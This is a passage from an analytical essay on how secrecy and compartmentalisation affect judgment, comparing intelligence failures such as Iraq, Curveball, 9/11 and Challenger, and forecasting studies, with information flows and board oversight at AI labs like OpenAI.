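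The officials did have an argument. Iraq had used chemical weapons, and had deceived and obstructed earlier inspectors. Cheney was also right that the atomic agency had missed a large secret programme before 1991. Suppose an official was 90% sure that the intelligence was right, and thought a general search would miss Iraq's weapons 80% of the time. If the search found nothing, the odds that the intelligence was right would fall from 9:1 to 7.2:1, and the official should still be 88% sure.

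But the inspectors were also checking specific claims. Suppose each check had a 70% chance of finding something if the intelligence was right. Three independent checks that found nothing would then lower the same official's confidence from 90% to about 20%. An official who believes in skilful concealment can reasonably discount a few failed checks, but discounting every one makes the inspections pointless.

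According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, nine months of searching by US and coalition forces after the invasion suggested that the inspectors had been finding what was there. SIPRI's *Twenty years ago in Iraq, ignoring the expert weapons inspectors* quotes David Kay, who had led the search, telling the US Senate in January 2004 that "we were almost all wrong".

The inquiries give good evidence that officials dismissed outsiders who turned out to be right, but it is less clear that they did so because the inspectors lacked clearances. Some officials had already committed themselves to war, and the agencies trusted unreliable secret sources, including the informant known as Curveball. The same officials might have dismissed even inspectors with full access to the intelligence.

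### The preference for classified sources

If insiders discount people without access, we would expect intelligence agencies to neglect open sources too, since these come largely from outsiders. Many intelligence officers say this happens. Pfaff and Miller (2021), in *From a Whisper to a Shout*, support the claim partly with figures on staffing and spending. They report that the CIA's Directorate of Operations, which runs its spies, has at least three times the staff and budget of its analysis directorate. The government's spending on security classification also rose from $8.65 billion in 2007 to $18.39 billion in 2017.

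These figures are weak evidence about judgment. Spies cost more than newspapers, so an agency that valued both equally would still spend more on spies. The cost of guarding secrets shows how much the government fears losing them, not how much its analysts trust them. A better test would compare how often analysts changed their forecasts after open and secret reports of similar accuracy.

Pfaff and Miller also make the insiders' case that outside opinion is "often ill-informed" because outsiders know little about what the agencies do. But they blame the agencies' silence for much of this, since people who can't learn about intelligence work from the agencies get their ideas from journalists and television dramas.

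### Outsiders and AI labs

There is much less evidence about AI labs. No commission is publicly known to have examined a frontier lab's files as the Iraq inquiries examined the intelligence agencies' files, and no one appears to have measured how much weight lab staff give to outsiders' estimates of risk. Public remarks by staff that critics haven't seen the internal evidence would not settle whether staff discount outsiders too heavily, because such remarks are usually true. A better test would be whether staff can say what kind of evidence a critic is missing and which of the critic's claims it would change.

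Outsiders get some facts wrong that insiders know. In the summer of 2025, for example, anyone judging AI's mathematical ability from OpenAI's public models would have underestimated it, because the company had not yet released its gold-medal model. But this kind of ignorance is often a poor reason to dismiss a warning. If a reviewer who has seen only weaker models puts a risk at 20%, seeing the newest model might well raise that estimate. An insider who settles on 5% because the reviewer "hasn't seen the new model" may be adjusting in the wrong direction.

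By contrast, a reviewer who doesn't know how well the lab monitors its models or protects their weights may overestimate the risk, and the insider could be right to stay near 2%. So before discounting an outsider, an insider should work out whether the outsider lacks facts about the model's capabilities or the lab's safeguards.

Outsiders can also reply that labs are responsible for what outsiders don't know. METR makes a version of this argument when it objects that nobody else can scrutinise private testing. Any damage to outsiders' credibility may last, since Yaniv and Kleinberger concluded that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. A critic who gets a secret fact wrong could lose credibility even on points that don't depend on it.

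Many of the people at risk of being ignored work inside the labs. While OpenAI was developing o1, employees without clearance for the project were outsiders to it, however much they knew about AI safety. If Ellsberg was right, colleagues with clearance would have found it harder to learn from them.

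## How much inside information improves forecasts

Insiders are right to give outsiders' forecasts little weight only if inside information makes their own forecasts much more accurate. Researchers can test this by collecting probabilities from people with and without access and comparing them with what happens. They have done this for intelligence analysts, but people often misquote the results. For AI labs, there is one informed guess and several surveys of what people expect, but apparently no published study that compares the accuracy of lab staff and outsiders.

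### Scoring a forecast

Most of these studies use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25. Some researchers also add the squared error in the probability given to the event not happening. This doubles every score, so their scale runs from 0 to 2.

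A good average score takes two skills. One is calibration, which means giving probabilities that match how often the events happen. About 20% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 20% will happen. The other is discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happen than to the ones that don't. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella.

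### Amateurs against analysts with secrets

IARPA, a research agency for US intelligence, ran a four-year forecasting tournament in the early 2010s. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won. It recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events and called the most accurate 2% "superforecasters". In November 2013 the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, citing an unnamed participant in the project, reported that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepts and other secret data. The figure spread, and Government Executive's *Predicting the Future May Be Easier Than You Think* (2016) repeated it as an established result.

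People usually trace the claim to a study that Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament for IARPA, wrote with colleagues. But Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company Good Judgment, point out that fewer than 20% of the study's questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, and they don't know what evidence he saw.

Goldstein and colleagues compared the volunteers with a prediction market on a classified network, open only to people in US intelligence. People in a prediction market trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as the group's estimate of the probability. If a share that pays $100 trades at $60, the estimate is 60%. The classified market used points instead of money. On 139 questions that ran from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, Good Judgment's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market.

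The outsiders' advantage was useful but not overwhelming. Their Brier score was 0.15, against 0.23 for the analysts, where a lower score means greater accuracy. If these scores are on the 0-to-2 scale, as in the project's own papers, the outsiders did as well as someone who always gives a 73% probability to the outcome that happens, and the analysts did as well as someone who always gives it 66%.

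It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from access to secret information. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review by the consultancy Arb Research, argues that part of the gap comes from how Good Judgment combined its forecasts, which heavily affected the outsiders' result.

| Method of combining the outsiders' forecasts | Result against the classified market |
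|---|---|
| Good Judgment's best algorithm | 34.7% lower error |
| A prediction market | About equal |
| A plain average | Notably worse |

The algorithm used each person's latest forecast, gave more weight to people with good records, and pushed the result toward 0 or 1. Goldstein and colleagues chose it after the fact because it had scored best, which makes it look slightly better than it is, though they replied that several other methods came within 2% of it. It drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler accept that no one has directly compared superforecasters with the analysts' market, or any individual superforecaster with any individual analyst.

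*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) shows how much the method of combining forecasts can matter. In the study, 535 Good Judgment volunteers traded in a market on geopolitical questions, such as whether China would seize a disputed shoal in the South China Sea, and stated a probability before each trade. On the 0-to-2 error scale, a plain average of the stated probabilities scored 0.283. Using only the most recent fifth of them lowered the score to 0.249, and also giving more weight to people with good records lowered it to 0.217. Finally, pushing the result toward 0 or 1, which turns a forecast of 70% into about 84%, lowered it to 0.210. Together, these changes cut the error by about a quarter without giving the forecasters any new information.

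But the market price in the same experiment scored 0.227, and the difference from 0.210 could easily be due to chance. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016), which used data from a large forecasting competition, also found no statistically significant difference between prediction markets and polls of forecasters working in teams. Replacing the analysts' market with a good algorithm might therefore have closed only some of the gap. The rest could reflect differences in training, effort or who chose to take part.

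The comparison between the two markets is the best evidence of how much secret information helps, because the outsiders and the analysts used roughly the same method. If access to intercepts gave analysts a large advantage on these questions, their market should have been more accurate than the outsiders' market, but it wasn't. If outsiders are about as accurate as insiders, insiders should give outsiders' estimates more weight than most people give to advice.

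Several things could have hidden an advantage from secret information, though. A commenter on Arb's review, who had co-written a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, noted that a classified market has few possible traders, so its prices may not reflect everything they know. Analysts may also have been forecasting outside their specialty, as when an expert on the Horn of Africa forecasts the price of the rouble. The same commenter suggested that analysts may have relied too heavily on secret information because it was secret. If so, access may not have helped them in practice, even if the information itself could have improved their forecasts.

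IARPA also had to leave out any question that would reveal a secret just by being asked publicly, and secret information may help most on those questions. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment concedes in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that the company's forecasts add little when there isn't much public information, as when leaders base a political decision on classified data.

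### Secret reports against a secret market

Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared the accuracy of the same classified market with that of the intelligence community's written reports. Everyone in the study had access to secrets, so it shows how much accuracy depends on how people use them, but not how much the secrets improved the forecasts.

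The researchers took 99 forecasts from 41 well-regarded reports, each a consensus of expert analysts from several agencies, and posted matching questions on the market. The reports used phrases such as "moderate confidence" instead of numbers, so five experienced analysts who had not written the reports judged what probability each forecast implied. On average, the market's forecasts were off by 0.302 and the reports' by 0.416. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.5.

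Traders had newer information than the reports, because the questions went up at least 13 days after publication. But the market's advantage was smallest where the delay was longest, which is the opposite of what one would expect if newer information explained the advantage.

Neither the reports nor the market was well calibrated. Of the events to which the reports seemed to give about a 70% chance, only a third happened, and the market did no better in that range. The readers' interpretations of the reports also differed by 50 percentage points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that more than one reader answered.

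Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers' interpretations of the reports probably reflected their own forecasts. Each reader had given a personal forecast just before interpreting the report, and the two numbers were strongly correlated (0.52). The personal forecasts were also about as accurate as the market. Their Brier score was 0.194 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the readers' interpretations of the reports. Mandel argued that if five people working alone could match the market, its success may have had little to do with the wisdom of crowds.

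In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) answered that readers' interpretations of the reports would correlate with their personal forecasts even without any bias. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a website's forecast will produce two similar lists, because both will be higher in summer. On average, each reader's interpretations had a correlation of 0.26 with other readers' personal forecasts, compared with 0.43 with the reader's own. This suggests that personal views explain about 12% of the variation in how readers interpreted the reports. Lehner and Stastny added that they had meant to score the reports as readers understood them, regardless of what the reports' writers meant.

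The reply deals well with the correlation, but it doesn't explain why individual readers did as well as the market. On either account, the people who read the reports forecast much less accurately than the experts who wrote them. It is less clear whether reading the reports helped. Readers' forecasts improved in 113 cases and got worse in 91, which could be chance, but in Mandel's figures their average Brier score improved from 0.194 to 0.150.

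Labs have the same problem when they describe a risk as "low". One board member may read this as 1% and another as 10%, and the evaluators may have meant something else.

### Well-calibrated secret forecasts

Secret forecasts can also be very accurate. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts of the Middle East and Africa made between 2005 and 2011. The analysts put numbers on their forecasts in internal drafts but left the numbers out of the finished reports.

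The forecast was on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. The average Brier score was 0.074 on a 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. Forecasting the overall rate of such events every time would have scored 0.240. Stated probabilities differed from actual frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. For example, events they put at 75% happened more often than that. The analysts were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers.

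Mandel and Barnes could not score every forecast. About a fifth of the forecasts with numbers had unclear outcomes, and about a sixth of all unconditional forecasts had no numbers. When the researchers filled in rough values for each of these groups, the average score rose only to 0.090 and 0.097, respectively.

The questions may have been easy. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) notes that more than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which means the analysts were nearly certain and right. Almost all the forecasts concerned events less than a year away. Tetlock and Mellers also say that their best tournament teams, who had no access to secret information, got similar scores over similar periods. Goldstein's figure for Good Judgment is consistent with this, since 0.15 on the doubled scale is 0.075 on the Canadian one. But the groups answered different questions,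 and forecasters can get good scores by answering easy ones.

The Canadian study had no comparison group without access to secret information, so it can't show whether that information improved the forecasts. It shows that working in secret need not make people overconfident. Mandel and Barnes think accountability may explain this, because the analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials, and colleagues often commented on drafts. If that is right, the effect of secrecy on calibration may depend on how many people inside the organisation are able and willing to object.

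### Why keeping score matters more in secret

Outsiders can score public forecasts but not secret ones, so if insiders don't score the secret ones, nobody knows how good they were. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, report that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy and therefore don't know what biases they have. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, criticise US agencies for the same reason. They add that the agencies' reputation for failure rests on a handful of cases, and that without scores nobody can tell whether it is deserved.

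Lehner, Michelson and Adelman found in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* that many people in US intelligence were resistant to measuring accuracy and preferred to have critics review the analysis. Such reviews can catch a bad argument, but they are unlikely to reveal that events an agency puts at 70% happen only a third of the time. Detecting this requires a record of many numerical forecasts with clear outcomes. Mandel and Barnes say that agencies lack such a record partly because analysts seldom use numbers, and perhaps also because some people are nervous about what it would show.

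An organisation that keeps a record of its forecasts can use it to correct its errors. Mandel and Barnes found that making the Canadian forecasts more extreme, for example by moving 75% to 90%, cut the average miscalibration from about 13 points to under 5. They warn other agencies not to copy this without first studying their own forecasts. The same adjustment would have made the US reports that Stastny and Lehner examined worse, since the events they forecast already happened less often than readers thought the reports implied.

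Without a record, an agency tends to learn only from its most embarrassing mistake. Tetlock and Mellers describe how an agency blamed for missing a threat becomes quicker to raise alarms, and one blamed for a false alarm becomes slower, without either getting better at telling real threats from false ones. A lab criticised for an overcautious delay or a harmful release could easily respond the same way.

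### What access to an AI lab is worth

In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares the private information that usually comes with a job at a frontier lab to a crystal ball that shows him what he would know in the future. He thinks the inside information would be about as useful for making AI go well as a crystal ball that saw 2.5 months ahead.

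The figure is Shlegeris's personal guess, and he says he isn't very sure of it. It is close to the median view of the lab employees he has informally asked. He is an outsider, but he talks to lab researchers all the time and hears plenty of gossip, so the figure would probably be higher for a professor or government official without those contacts.

Shlegeris gives several reasons for keeping the estimate low. Under pressure from competitors, labs have lately tended to release models soon after testing them. Anthropic did not release its Mythos model, but it published test results a month after starting to use it internally. Companies that release their models' weights reveal a lot about how to train a strong model, and Shlegeris thinks most of what we know about AI systems pursuing the wrong goals doesn't depend on secret details of training. Employees also have to wait for news from rival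 labs like everyone else, and compartmentalization keeps some of their own lab's secrets from them. Even so, he guesses that a technical employee closes more than half of the information gap between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

The advantage has sometimes been much larger. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1 secret for about ten. Before DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" results, people at OpenAI and Anthropic also knew how best to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. Anyone who knew these things early could have forecast AI progress better.

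On the other hand, ChatGPT's success seems to have surprised even the people who built it, and DeepSeek's V3 model was better than most employees of US labs expected. Shlegeris has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other labs already knew about the training method behind o1. If so, OpenAI misjudged how far ahead it was, which a lab needs to know when it argues that its model adds little to the danger from competitors.

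Measuring inside information by months of advance notice works better for some kinds than others. Two or three months' notice of a new model could nearly settle a question about the end of this year but do little for one about 2050. Some secrets never come out, so this measure can't capture their value. Shlegeris thinks the most valuable inside knowledge concerns how labs train models to behave well, what goes wrong, and how they fix it. Some employees he knows moderately changed their views of the danger after learning such things, though others say the private information made little difference. For judging risk, how many months ahead insiders are may matter less than whether outsiders ever get this kind of information.

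Shlegeris also warns that the gap could grow. If one lab's models speed up its research enough to give it a secure lead, it will have less reason to release them. Fewer rumours may get out, and outsiders may learn less about the lab's models from its finished products. Each month of delay would also matter more if progress were faster. In 2026, lab employees told Mills that their companies had far more powerful models than any they had released, which sounds something like the start of this. If they are right, the figure of 2.5 months may already be too low.

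### Lab staff and outside forecasters

Several surveys have asked lab staff and outsiders the same questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a three-year project whose experts include technical staff at frontier labs, academics, economists and policy specialists. *Introducing LEAP* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) reports no systematic differences between the forecasts of the experts in industry and those of the others. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compares the forecasts of frontier lab employees with those of economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Forecasts varied much less between these groups than within them.

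Lab leaders stand out more. According to the same 2025 findings from the Forecasting Research Institute, they expected significantly more progress than the median expert did. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* credits company leaders with the best view of the next generation of models. That could explain the difference, but then their technical staff would probably have high expectations too, and the surveys show little sign of this. Perhaps the leaders know things their staff don't, or perhaps the job of raising money for a lab attracts and rewards people with high expectations.

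These surveys compare beliefs, so they can't show who is right. They may also understate what insiders know, because an employee who has seen a secret result may not feel free to base a forecast on it, even in an anonymous survey.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares 2022 predictions of how well language models would do on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, with the models' later results. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. The experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that models achieved, while the superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

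Knowing the field helped here, which fits Arb Research's tentative view that expertise may improve forecasts more in machine learning than in geopolitics. But many AI experts have never worked at a frontier lab, so expertise doesn't imply access to secrets. The superforecasters may also have caught up with the experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster expected that by 2028 a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert said 2030.

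The same survey gives an example of what access might add. When it opened on 20 April 2026, the longest tasks on which any model had reached that 80% success rate took a human expert about 1.5 hours. Experts and superforecasters expected the figure to be about 3.5 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Mythos. An Anthropic employee who had worked with the model would probably have given a higher forecast, but the advantage would have lasted only a few weeks.

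*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate accuracy records for machine learning researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Organisers could add lab employees as another group. Labs could also do much of this privately by asking evaluators, people on other teams and a few outsiders to write down how well they expect a new model to do before each round of tests. After a dozen models, the lab would have some idea of how much weight to give each group's forecasts.

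### How labs differ from intelligence agencies

The evidence from intelligence work applies only partly to labs, because the secrets differ. An agency mostly wants to know what a foreign government intends, and that government may be trying to deceive it. A lab's main secret is its own product. Its staff can rerun the model, change the test, or examine the model's internals, while analysts had no such way to study Sadat. Inside information should therefore be more useful in a lab than it was in the tournament, at least for judging what a model can do.

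Lab secrets also tend to spread faster. Engineers change employers and have friends at other companies, and Shlegeris often hears about one lab from people who work at another. So insiders have less time to benefit from a secret before well-connected outsiders learn it. People without such contacts, including many who would be affected by a lab's mistakes, may have to wait until the lab publishes.

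When a lab releases a model, the public soon tests some of its claims. If the lab underestimated the model's abilities, users will often find out within weeks, whereas an agency may wait years for such feedback. Claims about rare disasters are much harder to test. Suppose one evaluator thinks each new model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and another thinks 5%. If ten models are released and none causes a catastrophe, that outcome had a probability of about 90% under the first estimate and about 60% under the second. Someone who began with equal confidence in the two estimates should now be only about 60% confident in the first. A lab can therefore have a good record of judging capabilities but almost no record of judging the most important risks. If it keeps a model internal, it also loses much of the public testing.

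Finally, intelligence analysts don't usually make policy, whereas a lab assesses a model, decides what to do about it, and sells it. One obvious reason to doubt its assessment is that the lab gains if customers think the model is powerful and regulators think it is safe. Acting on an assessment also makes it harder to check, even for an assessor with no interest in sales. Mandel and Barnes contrast intelligence analysts with doctors, who may be overconfident because they treat the patients whose prospects they judge. If the patient recovers, nobody asks whether the forecast was right. Lab staff are in the same position whenever they find a danger and add safeguards. If no harm follows, they will find it hard to tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous.

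## When each team holds only part of the evidence

An organisation can reach the wrong answer even if everyone in it weighs their own evidence correctly. This happens when the evidence is split so that each team's share supports the wrong answer. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, because the right answer becomes clear only when people pool facts that each of them holds alone.

Suppose four teams at a lab are judging whether a new model is dangerous. All four know the same three reassuring facts, and each team also knows one worrying fact that the others don't. Each team has more reassuring facts than worrying ones, so its evidence suggests the model is safe. But together the teams know four worrying facts and only three reassuring ones, so the full evidence suggests the model is dangerous.

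To put numbers on this, suppose everyone starts with even odds, each reassuring fact halves the odds that the model is dangerous, and each worrying fact doubles them. Each team then gets:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 2 = 1/4, which is a probability of 20%.

With all seven facts, the odds are:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 2, which is a probability of 67%.

If the teams report only their conclusions, their manager sees four estimates of 20%, and the agreement looks like confirmation. Averaging them still gives 20%. Treating them as independent evidence is even worse, because it counts every reassuring fact four times. Multiplying the odds this way gives 1/256, or about 0.4%.

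The manager can do better without learning any team's secret. A manager who knows that the three shared facts alone would give odds of 1/8 can infer that each team's private fact doubled them, and can work out the right answer from there. This works only if the four worrying facts are separate. If they all came from one faulty test, they should count once at most.

### Experiments on hidden profiles

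In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good qualities and four bad ones, while B and C had four of each. In some groups, every member read about all of these qualities. In the others, each member read about only two of A's good qualities but all four bad ones, along with a description that made B or C look good. Together, the members of these groups still had every fact, and the experimenters had warned them that the others might know different things.

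| What members read | Members who preferred A before discussion | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 67% | 83% |
| Part of the evidence, tilted toward B | 25% | 24% |
| Part of the evidence, half the group tilted toward B and half toward C | 21% | 12% |

Discussion did almost nothing to correct members' first impressions. Where members' partial evidence favoured B, their support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it. Across the experiment, 47 groups began with one candidate ahead, and that candidate won in 43 of them.

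Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. The more people know a fact, the more likely someone is to mention it. If each person has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know, a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time, compared with 30% for a fact known to only one. In the lab example, on average, 2.3 of the three reassuring facts and 1.2 of the four worrying ones would come up in a meeting of one person from each team. People also tend to argue for what they already prefer, which makes the imbalance worse.

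Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, tasks in which a group can find the right answer only by pooling what its members separately know. The studies covered more than 3,000 groups. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members had all the information, whether they talked in person or by computer. Groups may still fail after sharing every fact, because people judge new facts in light of the preference they already hold. Other experiments suggest that this bias alone would make almost half of groups fail.

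Getting people to bring up what only they know helps most. In Winquist and Larson (1998), *Information pooling*, groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They spent more time on facts that all three knew, but only the amount of discussion of facts that not everyone knew affected the quality of their decisions. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, found that groups in which at least two people already knew each other were best at identifying a suspect when the clues were split up, while groups of strangers were best when everyone had all the clues.

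*Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a summary of this research, adds that people mention more of their own facts if someone asks them before the meeting to recall what they know. It also says that disagreement helps. Stasser and Titus expected this too, but splitting a group between two wrong candidates did not help it find the right one. All seven groups that chose A despite the split evidence had at least two members who favoured A from the start. This may be why appointing a devil's advocate led to better decisions in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, though it also caused more personal conflict.

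The experimenters arranged the facts to mislead, so their results don't show how often real organisations face a hidden profile. If a lab's evidence were divided at random, most teams would usually lean towards the right conclusion, though less confidently than they should. But the division may not be random, because a lab has much more reason to restrict the details of how a model helped with a weapons task than the news that a model passed a standard test. Worrying facts would then be more likely to stay with one team, as in the example above.

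### Curveball

Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi chemical engineer who falsely claimed that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. He spoke to a foreign intelligence service, which would not let American officers question him. The US Defense Intelligence Agency received his statements from that service and sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. American intelligence agencies relied mainly on these reports when they judged, in their October 2002 estimate, that Iraq had biological weapons.

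The presidential commission that reviewed the Iraq intelligence found that different offices knew different things about the source known as Curveball. The defence officers who distributed his reports saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge his credibility. The analysts could check whether the laboratories he described were technically plausible, and found that they were. CIA officers who dealt with the foreign intelligence service handling him knew that he was hard to control. In autumn 2002, a representative of that service told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator.

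The division chief told the commission that he had thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had plenty of other sources. The October estimate gave the same impression by citing multiple sources for the mobile laboratories, but the others had supplied one report each. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in May 2002 that one of them was a fabricator, but it never withdrew his report, so analysts kept using it.

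So some of the people who doubted Curveball didn't know how much depended on him, while others relied on him without knowing about the doubts. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the claims to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. The commission found no evidence that the CIA's leaders had told him about the doubts.

But compartmentalization explains only part of this failure. The CIA's weapons analysts had heard several of the warnings and trusted Curveball anyway. When satellite images showed a wall across the path he said the trailers took, the analysts speculated that Iraq had put it up temporarily to deceive them. At a heated meeting in December 2002, a CIA operations officer argued that nobody should rely on Curveball, and a weapons analyst argued that his reporting was sound. The analyst prevailed, and the memo summarising the meeting played down the officer's objections.

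The doubts also seem to have grown milder as people wrote them down and passed them up the chain. The director and deputy director of the CIA both told the commission that nobody had warned them before the speech that Curveball might be a fabricator, but the division chief remembers warning them both.

### Two hijackers in 2000 and 2001

Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi were among the hijackers of 11 September 2001. In January 2000, they attended a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur while the CIA was tracking them. The CIA learned that month that Mihdhar had a US visa, and learned in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not get them onto the State Department's watchlist until late August 2001.

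According to the 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the attacks, the National Security Agency could easily have worked out Hazmi's full name from its own database. It didn't because it saw its job as answering other agencies' requests, and none of them had asked it to identify him.

On 11 June 2001, people who held several pieces of the missing information met in New York. According to the 9/11 Commission, an FBI analyst showed photographs from Kuala Lumpur to agents investigating the bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship. She had also read reports linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility, but believed the rules barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators. A CIA analyst at the meeting knew about Mihdhar's visa and Hazmi's flight. Nobody asked him what he knew, and he didn't volunteer it. He later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions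 about CIA information. The FBI analyst said she had assumed he would speak up if he knew the answers.

Mihdhar received a new visa two days later and flew to New York on 4 July. In late August, one of the Cole investigators asked to join the search for him. The FBI analyst refused, citing the "wall" between intelligence and criminal work. The commission concluded that everyone involved had misunderstood the rules, and that the investigator could have joined. Secrecy rules can therefore prevent cooperation that they allow, since people who are unsure of the rules tend to be cautious.

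Wider access would not have solved the problem by itself. The CIA inspector general's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that 50 to 60 people had read at least one of six cables about the men's travel. An FBI officer working at the CIA drafted a message to tell the FBI, but it was never sent, apparently because it was in the wrong format or needed editing. The inspector general blamed excessive workload, unclear responsibilities and mismanagement. The 9/11 Commission compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make them work as a team.

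It is hard to say whether pooling the information would have prevented the attacks. The commission thought detaining the two men could have derailed the plot, but that putting them on the watchlist would probably not have been enough, because al-Qaeda had adapted when other operatives failed to enter the country.

### The turn toward sharing, and the leaks

Need-to-know rules assume that somebody can tell in advance who will need a piece of information. The 9/11 Commission thought this assumption was mistaken, and pointed out that officials risked punishment for sharing too much but not for sharing too little. It proposed that agencies separate the information in a report from the details of how they obtained it, so that more people could read the information. Anyone who needed the details could ask for them, and the system would log the request. In 2004 Congress created a director of national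 intelligence and a national counterterrorism center, and required agencies to share information about terrorism, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

Wider access also made it easier for one person to leak a great deal. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a junior army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks more than 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. The State Department had put the cables on a network that the military could use, and cut the connection after the leak. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large collection of National Security Agency documents in 2013. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old airman who maintained computer systems, posted secret documents about the war in Ukraine online in 2022 and 2023.

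In fairness, the commission had proposed controlling access to each piece of data, whereas Manning was able to copy cables in bulk. But such controls are slow and expensive to build, and an organisation that opens its files before the controls are ready is exposed in the meantime.

### Structural secrecy at NASA

Information can also fail to reach the people who need it when nobody is trying to hide it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "structural secrecy" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against it. NASA officials challenged their evidence, and the company's managers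 overruled them. The senior NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the argument.

According to Vaughan, the division of labour in the shuttle programme was enough to keep information from the people at the top, even though no rule prevented anyone from telling them. Specialists worked on separate parts of the shuttle, and each level of review passed a shorter summary to the level above. The people at the top still had far more paper than they could read, so they relied on labels such as "acceptable risk", which left out most of the doubts behind them. An AI lab that abolished need-to-know rules would still have this problem, because its leaders also judge risk mainly from summaries.

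Vaughan's other explanation is that engineers and managers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made it seem more normal. Structural secrecy helps to explain why the last warning didn't reach the top, but not why NASA had kept flying with a flaw that many people knew about.

### Boards and safety bodies at AI labs

The best-documented cases at AI labs come from OpenAI, probably because its 2023 leadership crisis and a later lawsuit revealed so much. Other labs may have had similar problems that never became public.

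Helen Toner was on the OpenAI board that fired Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023. He returned within days, and she left the board. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2024), Toner said that Altman had for years made the board's job difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Engadget's *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter* reports her more serious claim that Altman often gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" for the board to know how well those processes worked.

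OpenAI said it was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", and that an outside law firm's review had found that the board didn't fire Altman over concerns about product safety. That may be true, but it doesn't address the claim that the board was poorly informed. Toner isn't a neutral witness, since she helped to fire Altman and has had to defend the decision ever since.

*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three controversial enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. According to Windows Central, a director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting, although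 Altman had been at the meeting.

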